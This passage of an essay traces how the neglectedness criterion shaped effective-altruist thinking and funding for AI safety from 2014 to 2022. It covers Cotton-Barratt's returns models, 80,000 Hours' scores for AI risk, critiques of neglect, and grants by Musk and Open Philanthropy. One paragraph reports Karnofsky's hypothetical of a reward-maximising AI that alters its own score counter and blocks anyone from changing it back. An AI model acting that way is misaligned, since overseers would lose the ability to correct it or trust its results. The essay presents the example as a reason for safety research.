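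The December 2014 version also allows for other people's money. If others are going to solve the problem eventually, an extra dollar only brings the solution forward, by about 1/*R* of a year, where *R* is now the field's annual spending. As an example, Cotton-Barratt guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is an even chance of it before total spending reaches 100 times its present level. The value of an extra dollar is then

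$1,000 billion × 0.5 / ($5 billion × 4.6) = $22.

This suits fusion better than an existential risk, because cheap electricity is useful whenever it arrives, while a safeguard that arrives after the catastrophe is worthless. Having the safeguard a year sooner avoids that year's danger, so the benefit depends on when the danger is greatest as well as on how large it is.

Cotton-Barratt has a separate argument for research fields that contain many problems, as they usually do. Imagine ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all with similar benefits. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions cost $10 million, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending produces ten more solutions, so the returns are again roughly logarithmic. Here they describe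 what the field would actually achieve, rather than only what someone who doesn't know how hard the problems are should expect.

The argument holds only if hard problems are not much more valuable than easy ones and no single discovery outweighs the rest. It also depends somewhat on how researchers choose their problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, a field has 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, and researchers work on all of them at once. When total effort doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns.

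He warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. AI safety was near its beginning in 2014, so the rule was least reliable in the cases where donors most wanted to apply it. The rule might fail there if, for example, a problem needs both an unknown insight and a $50 million laboratory. The first $1 million would then have no chance of solving the problem alone, however few people had tried.

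### How AI risk scored

When 80,000 Hours first rated causes in January 2014, its scores only compared the causes on its list. *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) says that they "do not correspond to any scale". By 2016, the scores were on a logarithmic scale, with every two points representing a factor of ten. Readers could add up a cause's scores to compare it with another, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

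For neglectedness, a field that receives $100 billion a year scores 0, and the score rises by two points for each tenfold drop in funding, up to 12 for $100,000 or less. The column still has the heading "Crowdedness Score", although less crowded fields score higher. A parallel scale covers staff, from a million people down to one, and the lower of the two scores counts. 80,000 Hours assumes that even an obscure problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise, which in most cases caps the score at 10. The system is convenient but makes large errors look small. One of 80,000 Hours' illustrations gives a field with $10 billion a score of 4 instead of 2, which makes it ten times as neglected as the table does.

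In a profile of AI risk that he wrote for 80,000 Hours in 2017, Robert Wiblin gave these scores:

| Factor | Estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A 1 to 10 per cent chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years | 15 out of 16 |
| Neglectedness | $10 million of funding a year | 8 out of 12 |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1 per cent | 4 out of 8 |

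The total is 27. On the scale for stakes, removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction scores 14 points and removing a 10 per cent risk scores 16, so 15 points correspond to removing a risk of about 3.2 per cent. Another $10 million would reduce the risk by one per cent of that, or 0.032 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 7 billion people, this comes to about one life saved in expectation for every $4.50.

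That is roughly 36 times less optimistic than Salamon's 2009 figure of 8 lives per dollar. Most of the difference is in the share of the risk that a dollar removes, which was 1 part in 61 million for Salamon and is 1 part in a billion here. The newer estimate isn't much better founded, since nobody had measured the effect of a doubling either. 80,000 Hours advises against putting weight on such conversions and prefers to use the scores to compare causes.

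Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that in 2016 AI risk ranked first of ten causes, with scores that made it over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, which ranked last. Neglect could account for that entire lead. With spending of about $300 billion a year, global health scores 0 for neglectedness on the published scale, eight points below AI risk, and eight points represent a factor of 10,000. This is only a rough check, because the 2016 version was also meant to count money that helped with a problem by accident, which was no longer counted after a change in February 2017. But it suggests that AI risk ranked first at least as much because little was spent on it as because the danger was large.

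80,000 Hours did not believe in differences that large. It wrote that an extreme score might be a mistake, and that work on causes that seem less pressing could turn out to be useful in unexpected ways. It was reasonably confident in a lead of four points or more, but considered three points a close call. Three points represent a factor of about 32, so by this standard a cause could look 30 times better than another and still not clearly be the better one to fund.

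The score also treats money and people as interchangeable. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on AI safety, which gives the same 8 points as $10 million. Yet he also reported a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, so a capable researcher who joined the field in 2017 could probably do more good than the score implied, and a donor somewhat less. By Wiblin's figures, funding had also tripled from $3 million in 2015 to $9 million in 2017. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar given in 2017 did a third as much good as one given in 2015.

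### Whether the criterion came from Bostrom

Bostrom published the formula's central comparison well before GiveWell Labs existed, in a 2002 footnote about spending a million dollars on existential risks or on world peace. The remark about the dung fly is less similar to that comparison because it doesn't mention money.

There is better evidence that the neglect criterion came from GiveWell. Karnofsky took "room for more funding" from GiveWell's routine questions to charities, and his post on the criteria for GiveWell Labs does not mention Bostrom. When 80,000 Hours adopted "crowdedness" in 2013, it also called the criterion "room for more resources", which is GiveWell's phrase with one word changed. 80,000 Hours also states that Coefficient Giving created the framework first, and its career guide credits Open Philanthropy and the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research group.

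GiveWell could easily have arrived at this idea without borrowing it. An organisation that recommends charities to thousands of donors will soon notice that some charities can't use any more money, and can easily go on to ask which causes other funders have overlooked. Diminishing returns were also a familiar idea in economics long before any of these people wrote. GiveWell may still have borrowed the idea, since acknowledgements don't record every influence and people often forget where they met an idea.

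Bostrom could have influenced GiveWell through mutual acquaintances. Karnofsky's conversations with Tallinn and the Singularity Institute's supporters may plausibly have led him to see neglect more as an attraction and less as a warning. But his posts from the period show little sign of this, and his 2012 advice to donors suggests the opposite.

The other personal links show that the two groups mixed, but not that the criterion passed from one to the other. The *EA Handbook*, a 2015 collection, has a chapter by Nick Beckstead, Peter Singer and Matt Wage on preventing human extinction, in the same part as an article by GiveWell. It also has a chapter by Carl Shulman on high-impact science. Toby Ord, who worked at Bostrom's institute, had an earlier and more definite influence. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide, he introduced its co-founder Benjamin Todd to data on the cost-effectiveness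 of health programmes, not on extinction, and these data eventually led Todd to start the organisation.

Cotton-Barratt is the clearest link between the criterion and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute published his December 2014 essay, and 80,000 Hours thanked him in particular when it revised its framework in 2017. But he describes the three-factor model as one that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours already used. He adds that he "did not set out to reproduce" it, and takes the agreement as some evidence that the model is robust. The evidence is modest, because any model in which each doubling of resources brings equal progress will have spending in the denominator. In this case the idea went from GiveWell to Bostrom's colleagues, who gave it a mathematical form and passed it back.

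GiveWell preferred the word "crowdedness" to "neglect". "Neglect" is at least as likely to have come from global health, where "neglected diseases" was a standard term, as from Bostrom, who used the word in 2002. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014) lists a study of neglected diseases among the first applications of Cotton-Barratt's methods.

Bostrom's influence on the scores for scale is much better documented. 80,000 Hours cites his argument that the best way to judge an action's effect on humanity's long-run welfare is by whether it raises or lowers existential risk, and it defines those scores by reductions in the risk of extinction. AI risk received 15 of its 27 points for scale. 80,000 Hours also consulted Bostrom, among others, for Wiblin's profile.

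GiveWell was moving towards the same subject before any of these scores appeared. In its plans for 2014, it named global catastrophic risks as one of two types of cause that it now knew well enough to consider for substantial funding over several years.

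## The dispute over whether neglected problems are better to fund

Once neglect had a score, people could dismiss a problem by pointing to its budget. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes repeated conversations in which people waved climate change away with the remark that it was not very neglected. 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change had listed the $8 billion a year that the US government spent on it among the main arguments against working on it. The essay finds this odd, because an entrepreneur would hardly see a large injection of cash into an industry as a reason to stay out. (Some entrepreneurs would, if the cash had gone to their competitors.)

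### Returns that rise before they fall

Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, questions whether the first dollars spent on a problem do the most good. He considers several obscure forms of animal suffering, including that of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, on which almost nobody seemed to be working. He at first counted this neglect as an advantage, but anyone who took up these problems would have no earlier research to build on, no experienced staff to hire and few supporters who had heard of the issue. By contrast, someone who wanted to help suicide hotlines could fund organisations that already knew how to run one.

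A simple curve shows how much such set-up costs can matter. Suppose that total spending of *R* solves this share of a problem:

*R*² / (*R*² + *c*²),

where *c* is the sum that would solve half of it, here $100 million. The value of an extra dollar is the slope of the curve, 2*Rc*² / (*R*² + *c*²)². By this formula an extra dollar does about 32 times as much at $50 million as at $1 million. The slope is steepest at about $58 million, and it takes about $450 million of spending to bring it back down to its level at $1 million.

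Under logarithmic returns, the dollar at $1 million would instead do 50 times as much as the dollar at $50 million, so the ratios under the two assumptions differ by a factor of 1,600. 80,000 Hours' equation holds in both cases, because on the non-logarithmic curve solvability is 1,600 times as high at $50 million as at $1 million, while neglectedness is a fiftieth as high. But on that curve, someone who gave the two fields the same solvability score would wrongly pick the one with $1 million.

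The size of the gift matters too. On this curve, $50 million solves 20 per cent of a single untouched problem, but only 0.01 per cent of each problem if it is spread over 50 of them. A commenter on Šimčikas's article therefore suggested that donors should judge neglect by how much their whole investment would add, since a large investment might get past the set-up costs.

Returns can also rise because later work builds on earlier work. Donny Feng thinks most real causes follow an S-shaped curve, and gives solar power as an example. Solar power supplies only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, though investors put $386 billion into renewable energy, mostly solar, in the first half of 2025. Feng argues that further investment still lowers costs and encourages people to build the storage and charging stations that make solar power more useful. This is a good argument for building more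 solar panels, but a weaker one for donating to the effort, because an extra $1 million would add only about 0.0003 per cent to that half-year's investment and the prospect of profit already attracts investors.

Work on some problems brings almost no benefit until it is finished. *Against neglectedness* gives eradicating a disease as an example, along with designing a friendly AI if even a small mistake in its goals would be disastrous. If the total work required is fixed, the last dollar counts as much as the first, so it doesn't matter how much others have already spent.

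In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, the philosophers Côté and Steuwer (2022) make a related objection to the way evaluators of aid charities predict what the next dollar will do from what the last ones did. Footbinding, for example, lasted for a thousand years in China and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Until then, a family that refused to bind its daughter's feet damaged her chances of marriage and changed nothing for anybody else. An evaluator who measured the results of a campaign against footbinding just before the practice collapsed would have given it a very low score.

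The best reply comes from Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty. Because nobody knows how much spending a solution will take, every dollar has some chance of completing it, so the expected benefit rises gradually with total spending.

The same reasoning works for the rising curve above. Suppose a donor doesn't know *c*, and thinks it equally likely to lie in each tenfold range between $1 million and $10 billion. Averaged over all these possibilities, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to

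*R* / (*R*² + *a*²) − *R* / (*R*² + *b*²),

where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest plausible values of *c*. A dollar at $1 million now does 25 times as much as one at $50 million, if we ignore anything the donor might have learned from the money already spent. The verdict has reversed. But if the donor is sure that *c* is at least $10 million, it reverses again, and the dollar at $50 million does about twice as much.

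So the reply works for donors who think a small sum might be enough, but sometimes donors know it isn't. A commenter on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Yet increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved very little, because distributing a vaccine to billions of people costs far more than that.

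Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee that returns diminish. If a custom will collapse once some number of a village's 1,000 families abandon it, and every number is equally likely, the first family to leave has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive. If 500 families have left and the custom survives, the next has a 1 in 500 chance, so returns rise as more families leave. Returns would diminish only if the threshold were about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 families as between 100 and 1,000. That is implausible for a village custom, but more plausible for a research problem that nobody understands.

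The history of research does not settle whether returns normally diminish, partly because the answer depends on how progress is measured. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. But each doubling now starts from a much larger number, so each researcher adds tens of thousands of times as many transistors as before. A donor has to decide which measure is closer to the good the work does.

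### Neglected for good reason

A problem may have little money because other people considered it and had good reason not to fund it. In the extreme case, all donors would have the same values and perfect information, and would keep moving money until the last dollar did as much good in one field as in another. If one field then had $1 million and another had $100 million, the field with less money would be less important or harder to make progress on. A new donor would do no more good by choosing it over the other, and fields with no money would be the worst choices.

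Real donors are far from allocating their money perfectly, but some of them know things that a newcomer doesn't. Suppose two problems seem equally important and equally solvable to you, and one gets a hundredth of the other's funding. If returns are logarithmic and other donors have merely overlooked the smaller field, a dollar does 100 times as much good there. If they have allocated their money perfectly, a dollar does the same good in both. Even if you think there is a 90 per cent chance that their allocation is perfect, a dollar still does about 11 times as much good in the smaller field on average.

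A large enough gap in funding can therefore justify supporting a neglected cause despite considerable doubt. But the percentage is hard to choose. Someone who searches thousands of ignored causes for the one that looks best will mostly find causes that others had good reason to ignore, so 90 per cent may be far too low.

Kwa argues that differences in solvability are usually limited. His typical problem has a 10 per cent chance of being solved if its resources double. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. He also thinks that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10 per cent chance of starting a colony on Mars. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times easier than the typical one, but such problems are rare. So most problems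 worth considering lie within a hundredfold range.

A reader asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion. Kwa answered that his assumption was that solvability does not change much with neglect, which implies the conclusion. Anyone who thinks neglected problems tend to be hard will reject this assumption. Kwa himself makes an exception for problems such as teleportation, which nobody has a plan for solving.

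Another commenter thought the argument fails for problems with almost no funding. The commenter had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and rejected it because there seemed to be no organisations in the area to fund. Money could perhaps create such organisations, but it is not obvious how quickly.

The usual answer is that neglect is weak evidence against funding a problem when we know of another reason for the neglect. Donors can look for such reasons. For example, voters and philanthropists tend to give little weight to foreigners, animals and people who do not yet exist, so a donor who cares about these groups can expect to find good opportunities that others have passed over. For existential risk, the proposed reason is that safety is a global public good and countries free-ride on one another. A donor who relies on such a reason is using more information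 than the size of the budget, and should be less interested in problems whose neglect is unexplained.

### What to count

80,000 Hours scores a field's neglectedness by both money and staff, and uses the lower score. In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, an 80,000 Hours staff member suggested instead measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. If a field has 100 workers and its funding rises from $10 million to $40 million, its effective resources double, and so does the amount that one more worker adds to them. If returns to effective resources are logarithmic, these two changes cancel out and another worker is as valuable as before. Under the published scoring system, the field would look only a quarter as good for that worker.

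Much of the money in a field may also go to the wrong things. *Against neglectedness* points out that some climate campaigners promote nuclear power while others fight it, and total climate spending includes money for both. It also reports finding only 4 charities that seemed to focus on factory farming among the 76 on Wikipedia's list of British animal charities. A donor who rejected animal welfare as crowded would have counted a lot of money meant for cats and dogs.

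How neglected a problem seems also depends on whether future spending is counted. In early 2020, almost nothing had been spent on a COVID-19 vaccine, but it was certain to attract billions of dollars. A donor who looked only at past spending would have thought it extraordinarily neglected. Oesterheld distinguishes several meanings of neglectedness and expects that people mostly use the ones that are easiest to measure.

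A larger problem is where to draw the boundary. According to *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, the world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction of that on ways to feed people if prevention fails. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, for example, studies foods that people could produce without sunlight. The following figures are invented, but they show how such a division can change a donor's choice:

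| Field | Stakes | Annual spending | Stakes per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war as a whole | 100 | $300 million | 0.33 |
| Some other problem | 100 | $30 million | 3.3 |
| Food after a nuclear war | 20 | $3 million | 6.7 |

If solvability is the same throughout, a donor who treats nuclear war as one problem will prefer the other problem by a factor of ten. A donor who considers emergency food separately will prefer that by a factor of two. Neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic. (It would be a mistake to set the $3 million for food against the full 100 units of stakes, since food would not save the people whom the bombs kill.)

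Looking for neglected solutions to crowded problems is sensible, but those solutions may also be neglected for good reasons. A biotechnologist commented that a company he was applying to had almost no competition as a maker of sensors based on aptamers, a kind of molecule, but massive competition from other products with the same use. Customers presumably cared more about the use.

People can also easily be wrong about what others are funding. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives rainforest protection as an example of a neglected solution to climate change, but a commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as such natural solutions.

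Broad problem categories are still useful for some decisions. Another commenter pointed out that someone choosing a career can aim to work on a broad problem for 20 years, while the best solution to it will probably change much sooner. A donor deciding where to give this month needs the broad category much less.

### Estimating the effect directly

*Against neglectedness* compares 80,000 Hours' equation to one that both multiplies and divides the good done per dollar by the number of dragons in Westeros, the continent in *Game of Thrones*. The number of dragons cancels out, as does the percentage increase in resources in 80,000 Hours' equation. That equation also can't be applied to a problem that nobody has worked on, because any increase from zero is an infinite percentage increase.

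A donor who can estimate the effect of the next dollar doesn't need to know how neglected the problem is. Someone deciding whether to buy mosquito nets for a district will want to know how many households already have them, but once the estimate includes that, total world spending on malaria adds no useful information. A large total can also mislead donors. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy funded protein design work that later won a Nobel Prize.

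Defenders of the criterion reply that nobody can estimate the effect of an additional dollar in each of thousands of causes, so donors need a quick way to decide which ones to examine. Oesterheld notes that if one defines the three factors so exactly that their product equals expected value, they are no longer the rough guides that people use. On this view, neglect is a reason to investigate a cause further, and it matters less once donors have done so.

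This is a good reason to use neglect as a screen, but not to give it the same weight as importance and solvability in a final score. *Against neglectedness* argues that even a shallow investigation of a cause provides much better evidence than the rule does. That seems right for causes with measurable results, but it is less clear for speculative research, where direct estimates can be terrible. Salamon, for example, later withdrew her direct estimate of eight lives per dollar.

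Côté and Steuwer add that refusing to fund anything without a good estimate has its own drawback. If a method measures the effects of mosquito nets accurately but nearly always misses the effects of campaigns against harmful customs, its results can't show that nets are the better use of money. They accept that a donor may reasonably prefer strong evidence of a good result to weak evidence of a better one, as GiveWell says it generally does, but they don't think giving effectively requires this preference. If all donors follow it, they will keep choosing health and income over goods that are harder to measure, such as liberty.

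### What other donors do

Other donors' plans matter as well as their past gifts, as Cotton-Barratt stresses, and those plans may depend on the same criterion.

Suppose a field has $1 million, returns are logarithmic, and two donors independently decide to add $10 million each. Each expects to multiply the field's resources by 11. Together they multiply them by 21, but the logarithm of 21 is only about 1.27 times the logarithm of 11, so each achieves on average 63 per cent of what they expected. This will happen more often as more donors use neglectedness as a criterion, unless they tell each other their plans.

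When returns rise at first, the opposite can happen. On the curve with *c* at $100 million, one donor who puts $50 million into an untouched problem solves 20 per cent of it, and a second who does the same brings the total to 50 per cent. The second donor adds more, but only because the first has already given. If each waits for the other, the problem gets nothing. Côté and Steuwer describe dividing the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over all the orders in which they could have joined. Here each donor gets credit for 25 percentage points. Côté and Steuwer note that donors seldom know the curve well enough to do the calculation.

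An established field may also have better organisations. In Šimčikas's example, suicide hotlines have people who can train new staff, and donors outside effective altruism who already understand the work. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) urges effective altruists to join large social movements, where extra support could speed up change already under way. That may well be true of some movements, but someone would have to show that another thousand supporters make a difference to a movement that already has millions, and its size is no evidence of that.

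*Against neglectedness* argues more persuasively that a few people tend to do most of the important work on a problem, so a scientist who is brilliant at battery chemistry and mediocre at philosophy may do more good in battery chemistry, even if that field is more crowded. 80,000 Hours' staff replied that their method already allows for this, because personal fit can change a score by a factor of up to 100. Personal fit matters less to donors, because money is not better suited to one field than another, but it still matters when they choose whom to fund.

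### Learning about a field and starting one

Another argument for funding neglected problems, which does not depend on diminishing returns, is that donors may learn more from an early study of an ignored subject than from another study of a familiar one. Šimčikas accepts that this benefit can outweigh the set-up costs.

The value of a study's findings depends on how much money donors would move because of them. Suppose a $1 million study has a 5 per cent chance of finding a use of money that is ten times as good as anything donors now fund. If donors would then move $100 million to it, the study is worth $45 million of ordinary donations. If they would move only $1 million, the study is worth $450,000, which is less than it cost.

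Research on a crowded field can be just as valuable as research on a neglected one. A $1 million study with a 5 per cent chance of showing that a $1 billion programme achieves nothing is worth $50 million, if the money would then go to something of ordinary value. Donors who only test new ideas will also fund many that do not work. If 5 out of 100 ideas are good, and 80 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the rest pass their studies, about four good ideas and five bad ones will pass.

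The other argument is that the first donors to a field can attract others to it. They pay for the early papers and the first jobs, which give later researchers an existing field to join. Feng mentions that a gift to an obscure field may also draw other donors' attention to it, whereas one more gift to a famous cause probably will not.

An early donation that achieves little directly because of set-up costs can still be valuable if it attracts more money. On the rising curve, the first $1 million solves only 0.01 per cent of the problem, but if it attracts another $49 million, the total solves 20 per cent. How much credit the first donor deserves depends on whether the later money would have come anyway and what it would have achieved elsewhere. Founders can also do lasting damage by persuading those who follow them to adopt a bad approach, as Karnofsky feared the Singularity Institute might.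 The prospect of attracting others is a reason to start a field, but a much weaker reason to keep funding it after they have joined.

### Existential-risk research

The objection from rising returns applies to some existential risks much more than others. An asteroid survey makes the world a little safer with each large object it finds, and astronomers find the largest and brightest first, so its returns should diminish. Monitoring sewage for new viruses in one city is useful even if no other city does it. But partial progress on the goals of a superhumanly intelligent AI might save nobody, if a nearly correct solution would be as deadly as a bad one. A donor would then have to consider whether the whole effort will be large enough to succeed.

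Many researchers hope that better methods will gradually reduce the danger, which would make small contributions worthwhile. One commenter on Šimčikas's article thought that AI safety was still at a stage where extra work achieved little, because nobody was building anything resembling dangerous AI and research papers could only inform more papers. That has changed, since researchers can now test their methods on powerful systems.

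The argument that neglect is redundant is weak here, because nobody can directly measure how much a grant lowers the chance of extinction. But the same difficulty also weakens the defence from the value of information. Even an excellent study of AI safety may leave donors unsure whether it has made a catastrophe less likely, whereas a trial can show whether a vaccine works. Donors can still learn narrower things, such as whether a technique makes an existing model more honest or whether a research group does competent work.

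Donors may not even know whether the effect is good or bad. According to a commenter on Kwa's article, Muehlhauser, the former head of the Singularity Institute, said that almost all the AI governance proposals he examined were as likely to do harm as good. If a proposal's expected benefit is zero, it remains zero however few people work on it.

The boundary problem is especially hard for existential risk because so much of the relevant work goes on under other names. A donor will learn more by asking whether a specific activity, such as research on food after a nuclear war, is neglected.

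The public-good explanation may explain why governments neglect existential risk, but it is little help in choosing between the risks, since free riding affects protection against all of them. A donor can't use it to determine whether nanotechnology gets less money than AI because people have overlooked it or because they judged it less dangerous. It also doesn't explain the choices of philanthropists who have decided to pay for humanity's safety even though most of the benefit goes to others. If several such donors have studied a project and turned it down, its supporters can no longer blame free riding for those rejections.

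## Money for AI safety from 2014 to 2022

At the start of 2015, hardly anyone was paid to work on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary report from that year, puts the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each and mentions a couple of newer organisations. In 2022, four funds together gave well over $100 million. Several of the donors explained their decisions at the time and often cited neglect as a reason, but it seldom decided how much they gave or when.

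### Elon Musk's $10 million

Volunteers including Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute in Boston in 2014. In January 2015 it held an AI conference in Puerto Rico, which Tallinn paid for, according to CSER (2015). Many leading AI researchers then signed an open letter calling for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

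Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes Musk's reason for giving: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk agreed with them, but he did not say he was giving because the subject was neglected. A letter signed by leading researchers is reassuring to a donor who worries that experts have looked at a problem and dismissed it. But the letter is evidence of importance, and a long list of famous signatures suggests that the subject is becoming less neglected.

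The argument from neglect came from the people who received the money. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told a reporter that all earlier investment had gone into making AI systems more intelligent, and that "this is the first time there's been an investment in the other", meaning the wisdom with which people manage them (Carrier Management, 2015). He exaggerated, since donors had supported MIRI for almost 15 years. Open Philanthropy made the more careful claim that these were the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes the AI researcher Francesca Rossi, who had just won one of the programme's grants, as saying that it "fills a gap" in international funding.

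The applications are better evidence that the field could use more money. Future of Life Institute (2015) reported about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total, for a first round of only $6 million. Four years earlier, the Singularity Institute had told Karnofsky that it had no immediate plans for more funding. The $100 million surely overstates how much the field could use, because researchers can describe a lot of existing work as safety research when somebody offers to pay for it. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the Future of Life Institute had led it to expect, but still enough to add $1,186,000 of its own.

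It thought that the programme would almost certainly not have funded the extra projects otherwise, though some would probably have found money elsewhere. This was partly because Musk's gift came with the condition that the institute pay it out in three equal yearly instalments of $2 million. A one-year project would use money from the first instalment and leave a matching sum unspent in each of the next two. A small donation without that condition could therefore do an unusual amount of good, for a reason that estimates of the field's total budget would not have shown.

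In July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that £1 million of it, around a fifth, would go to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, which already studied existential risk. Researchers in deep learning, the method behind today's most capable AI systems, got less than Open Philanthropy would have liked. Some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, perhaps because the organisers advised finalists to ask for less than $100,000, which was hardly worth the paperwork. Three years later, another $2 million of Musk's money went to ten projects on AI with abilities as general as a person's, according to Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018).

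### Open Philanthropy chooses AI risk

Neglect helped draw Open Philanthropy's attention to AI. In its 2015 report, Open Philanthropy says it thought the topic was worth a look because the stakes were high and philanthropists seemed to be paying it little attention. Its staff then tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments about AI risk.

Open Philanthropy could not tell from the open letter how many signatories thought that losing control of an advanced AI was worth researching. If many did, it reasoned, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If the others had signed without thinking about the danger, it saw that as a reason to invest too, because the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so. Both arguments are reasonable, since the first concerns importance and the second neglect. But if the letter supports the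 cause whatever its signatories meant, it did little to test the case for funding.

Open Philanthropy named AI a priority in March 2015, and in 2016 it decided to spend more of its senior staff's time on AI than on any other focus area. Karnofsky explained the decision in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an Open Philanthropy blog post of 6 May 2016 with the same main title as the earlier report. He called the cause "highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists". He knew of only a few organisations that focused on the risks, most of them connected with effective altruism. Musk had by then turned his attention to OpenAI, a new AI laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on Musk's scale. He gave the loss of jobs to AI a lower priority than other dangers, partly because it was somewhat less neglected.

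Yet neglect can't explain why Open Philanthropy acted in 2016 and not earlier. Karnofsky wrote that he had long seen the cause as important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation had been about its tractability. If anything, Musk's funding had made the field less neglected since 2012, when Karnofsky criticized the Singularity Institute.

Karnofsky also now thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that somebody would develop "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He had also come to believe that researchers could already do useful technical work. His example was a system that learns by trying to maximise a reward, such as the score in a video game. A capable enough version might learn to get the maximum reward by altering its own score counter and preventing anyone from changing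 it back. Tests might not reveal the problem, because the system could do this only once it had considerable ability and access to the outside world. Without the 20-year forecast, Karnofsky would still have made AI a focus area, but not such a high priority.

Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" grants in AI safety, which counted against the cause because he normally preferred causes with plenty of them. In 2011 he had called room for more funding the one quality that a project could not do without. Now he accepted the shortage and planned to help create good places to put money, through fellowships, academic centres and calls for proposals. This is a much better response to a neglected field than waiting for organisations to form, but it relies on the funder's ability to build a field.

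He also had doubts about the neglect itself. He called the case for it "fairly strong", but thought that well-funded AI laboratories might end up pursuing every useful approach and make Open Philanthropy's work superfluous. He worried too that he and his advisers were in an echo chamber, so Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside its circle and spoke with 25 of them. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, although a few prominent people who seemed likely to be very sceptical declined to talk. Most of the researchers who did talk had not spent much time thinking about the risks, which is decent evidence of neglect that does not rely on funding figures.

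The grants to MIRI show that neglect alone was not enough to attract large funding. MIRI had worked on AI safety long before it was fashionable, and few others did similar research. But Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 because it was unconvinced by the research approach. Open Philanthropy recalled this in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), the announcement of a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years.

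### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute $1,995,425, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017). That month it also announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, 15 times as much. OpenAI was then a non-profit that worked mostly on making AI more capable.

Open Philanthropy (2017) raised neglect in its explanation of the grant only by linking to Karnofsky's general case for working on AI. It expected the main benefits to come from a partnership, "rather than simply from contributing funding toward OpenAI's work". Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had replied with this larger proposal.

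The other reason was Open Philanthropy's view that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely be an "extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that studied only the risks. It even counted OpenAI's other income in favour of such a large grant, because it disliked providing too much of any one organisation's budget.

This reasoning can still be read as partly an argument from neglect. Few people at the leading AI companies worked on safety in 2017, and Open Philanthropy hoped that its influence would increase their number. It considered attention to safety inside an important company scarce. OpenAI was not short of money, so a funder who judged how neglected it was by its budget would have sent the $30 million elsewhere.

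The grant drew criticism almost at once. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that OpenAI would push DeepMind, then widely seen as the leading laboratory, into a race in which both would be tempted to skip precautions, and that publishing OpenAI's research would help other competitors too. He thought that even if the research proved unrelated to superintelligence, OpenAI would divert money and talent from the people working on the real problem. He also complained that Open Philanthropy did not think OpenAI was underfunded, and that Karnofsky would spend some of his limited time there.

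Commenters on Hoffman's post disputed the idea of a two-sided race. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu also had large AI research groups, and one commenter thought DeepMind had done far more than OpenAI to start a race in Asia when its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. Another pointed out that AI researchers were more likely to listen to warnings from a laboratory that did excellent research than from MIRI. These are fair replies to the claim that OpenAI caused the race, but they don't show that giving OpenAI $30 million was better than giving it nothing.

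Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He also said that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in the company's early decisions.

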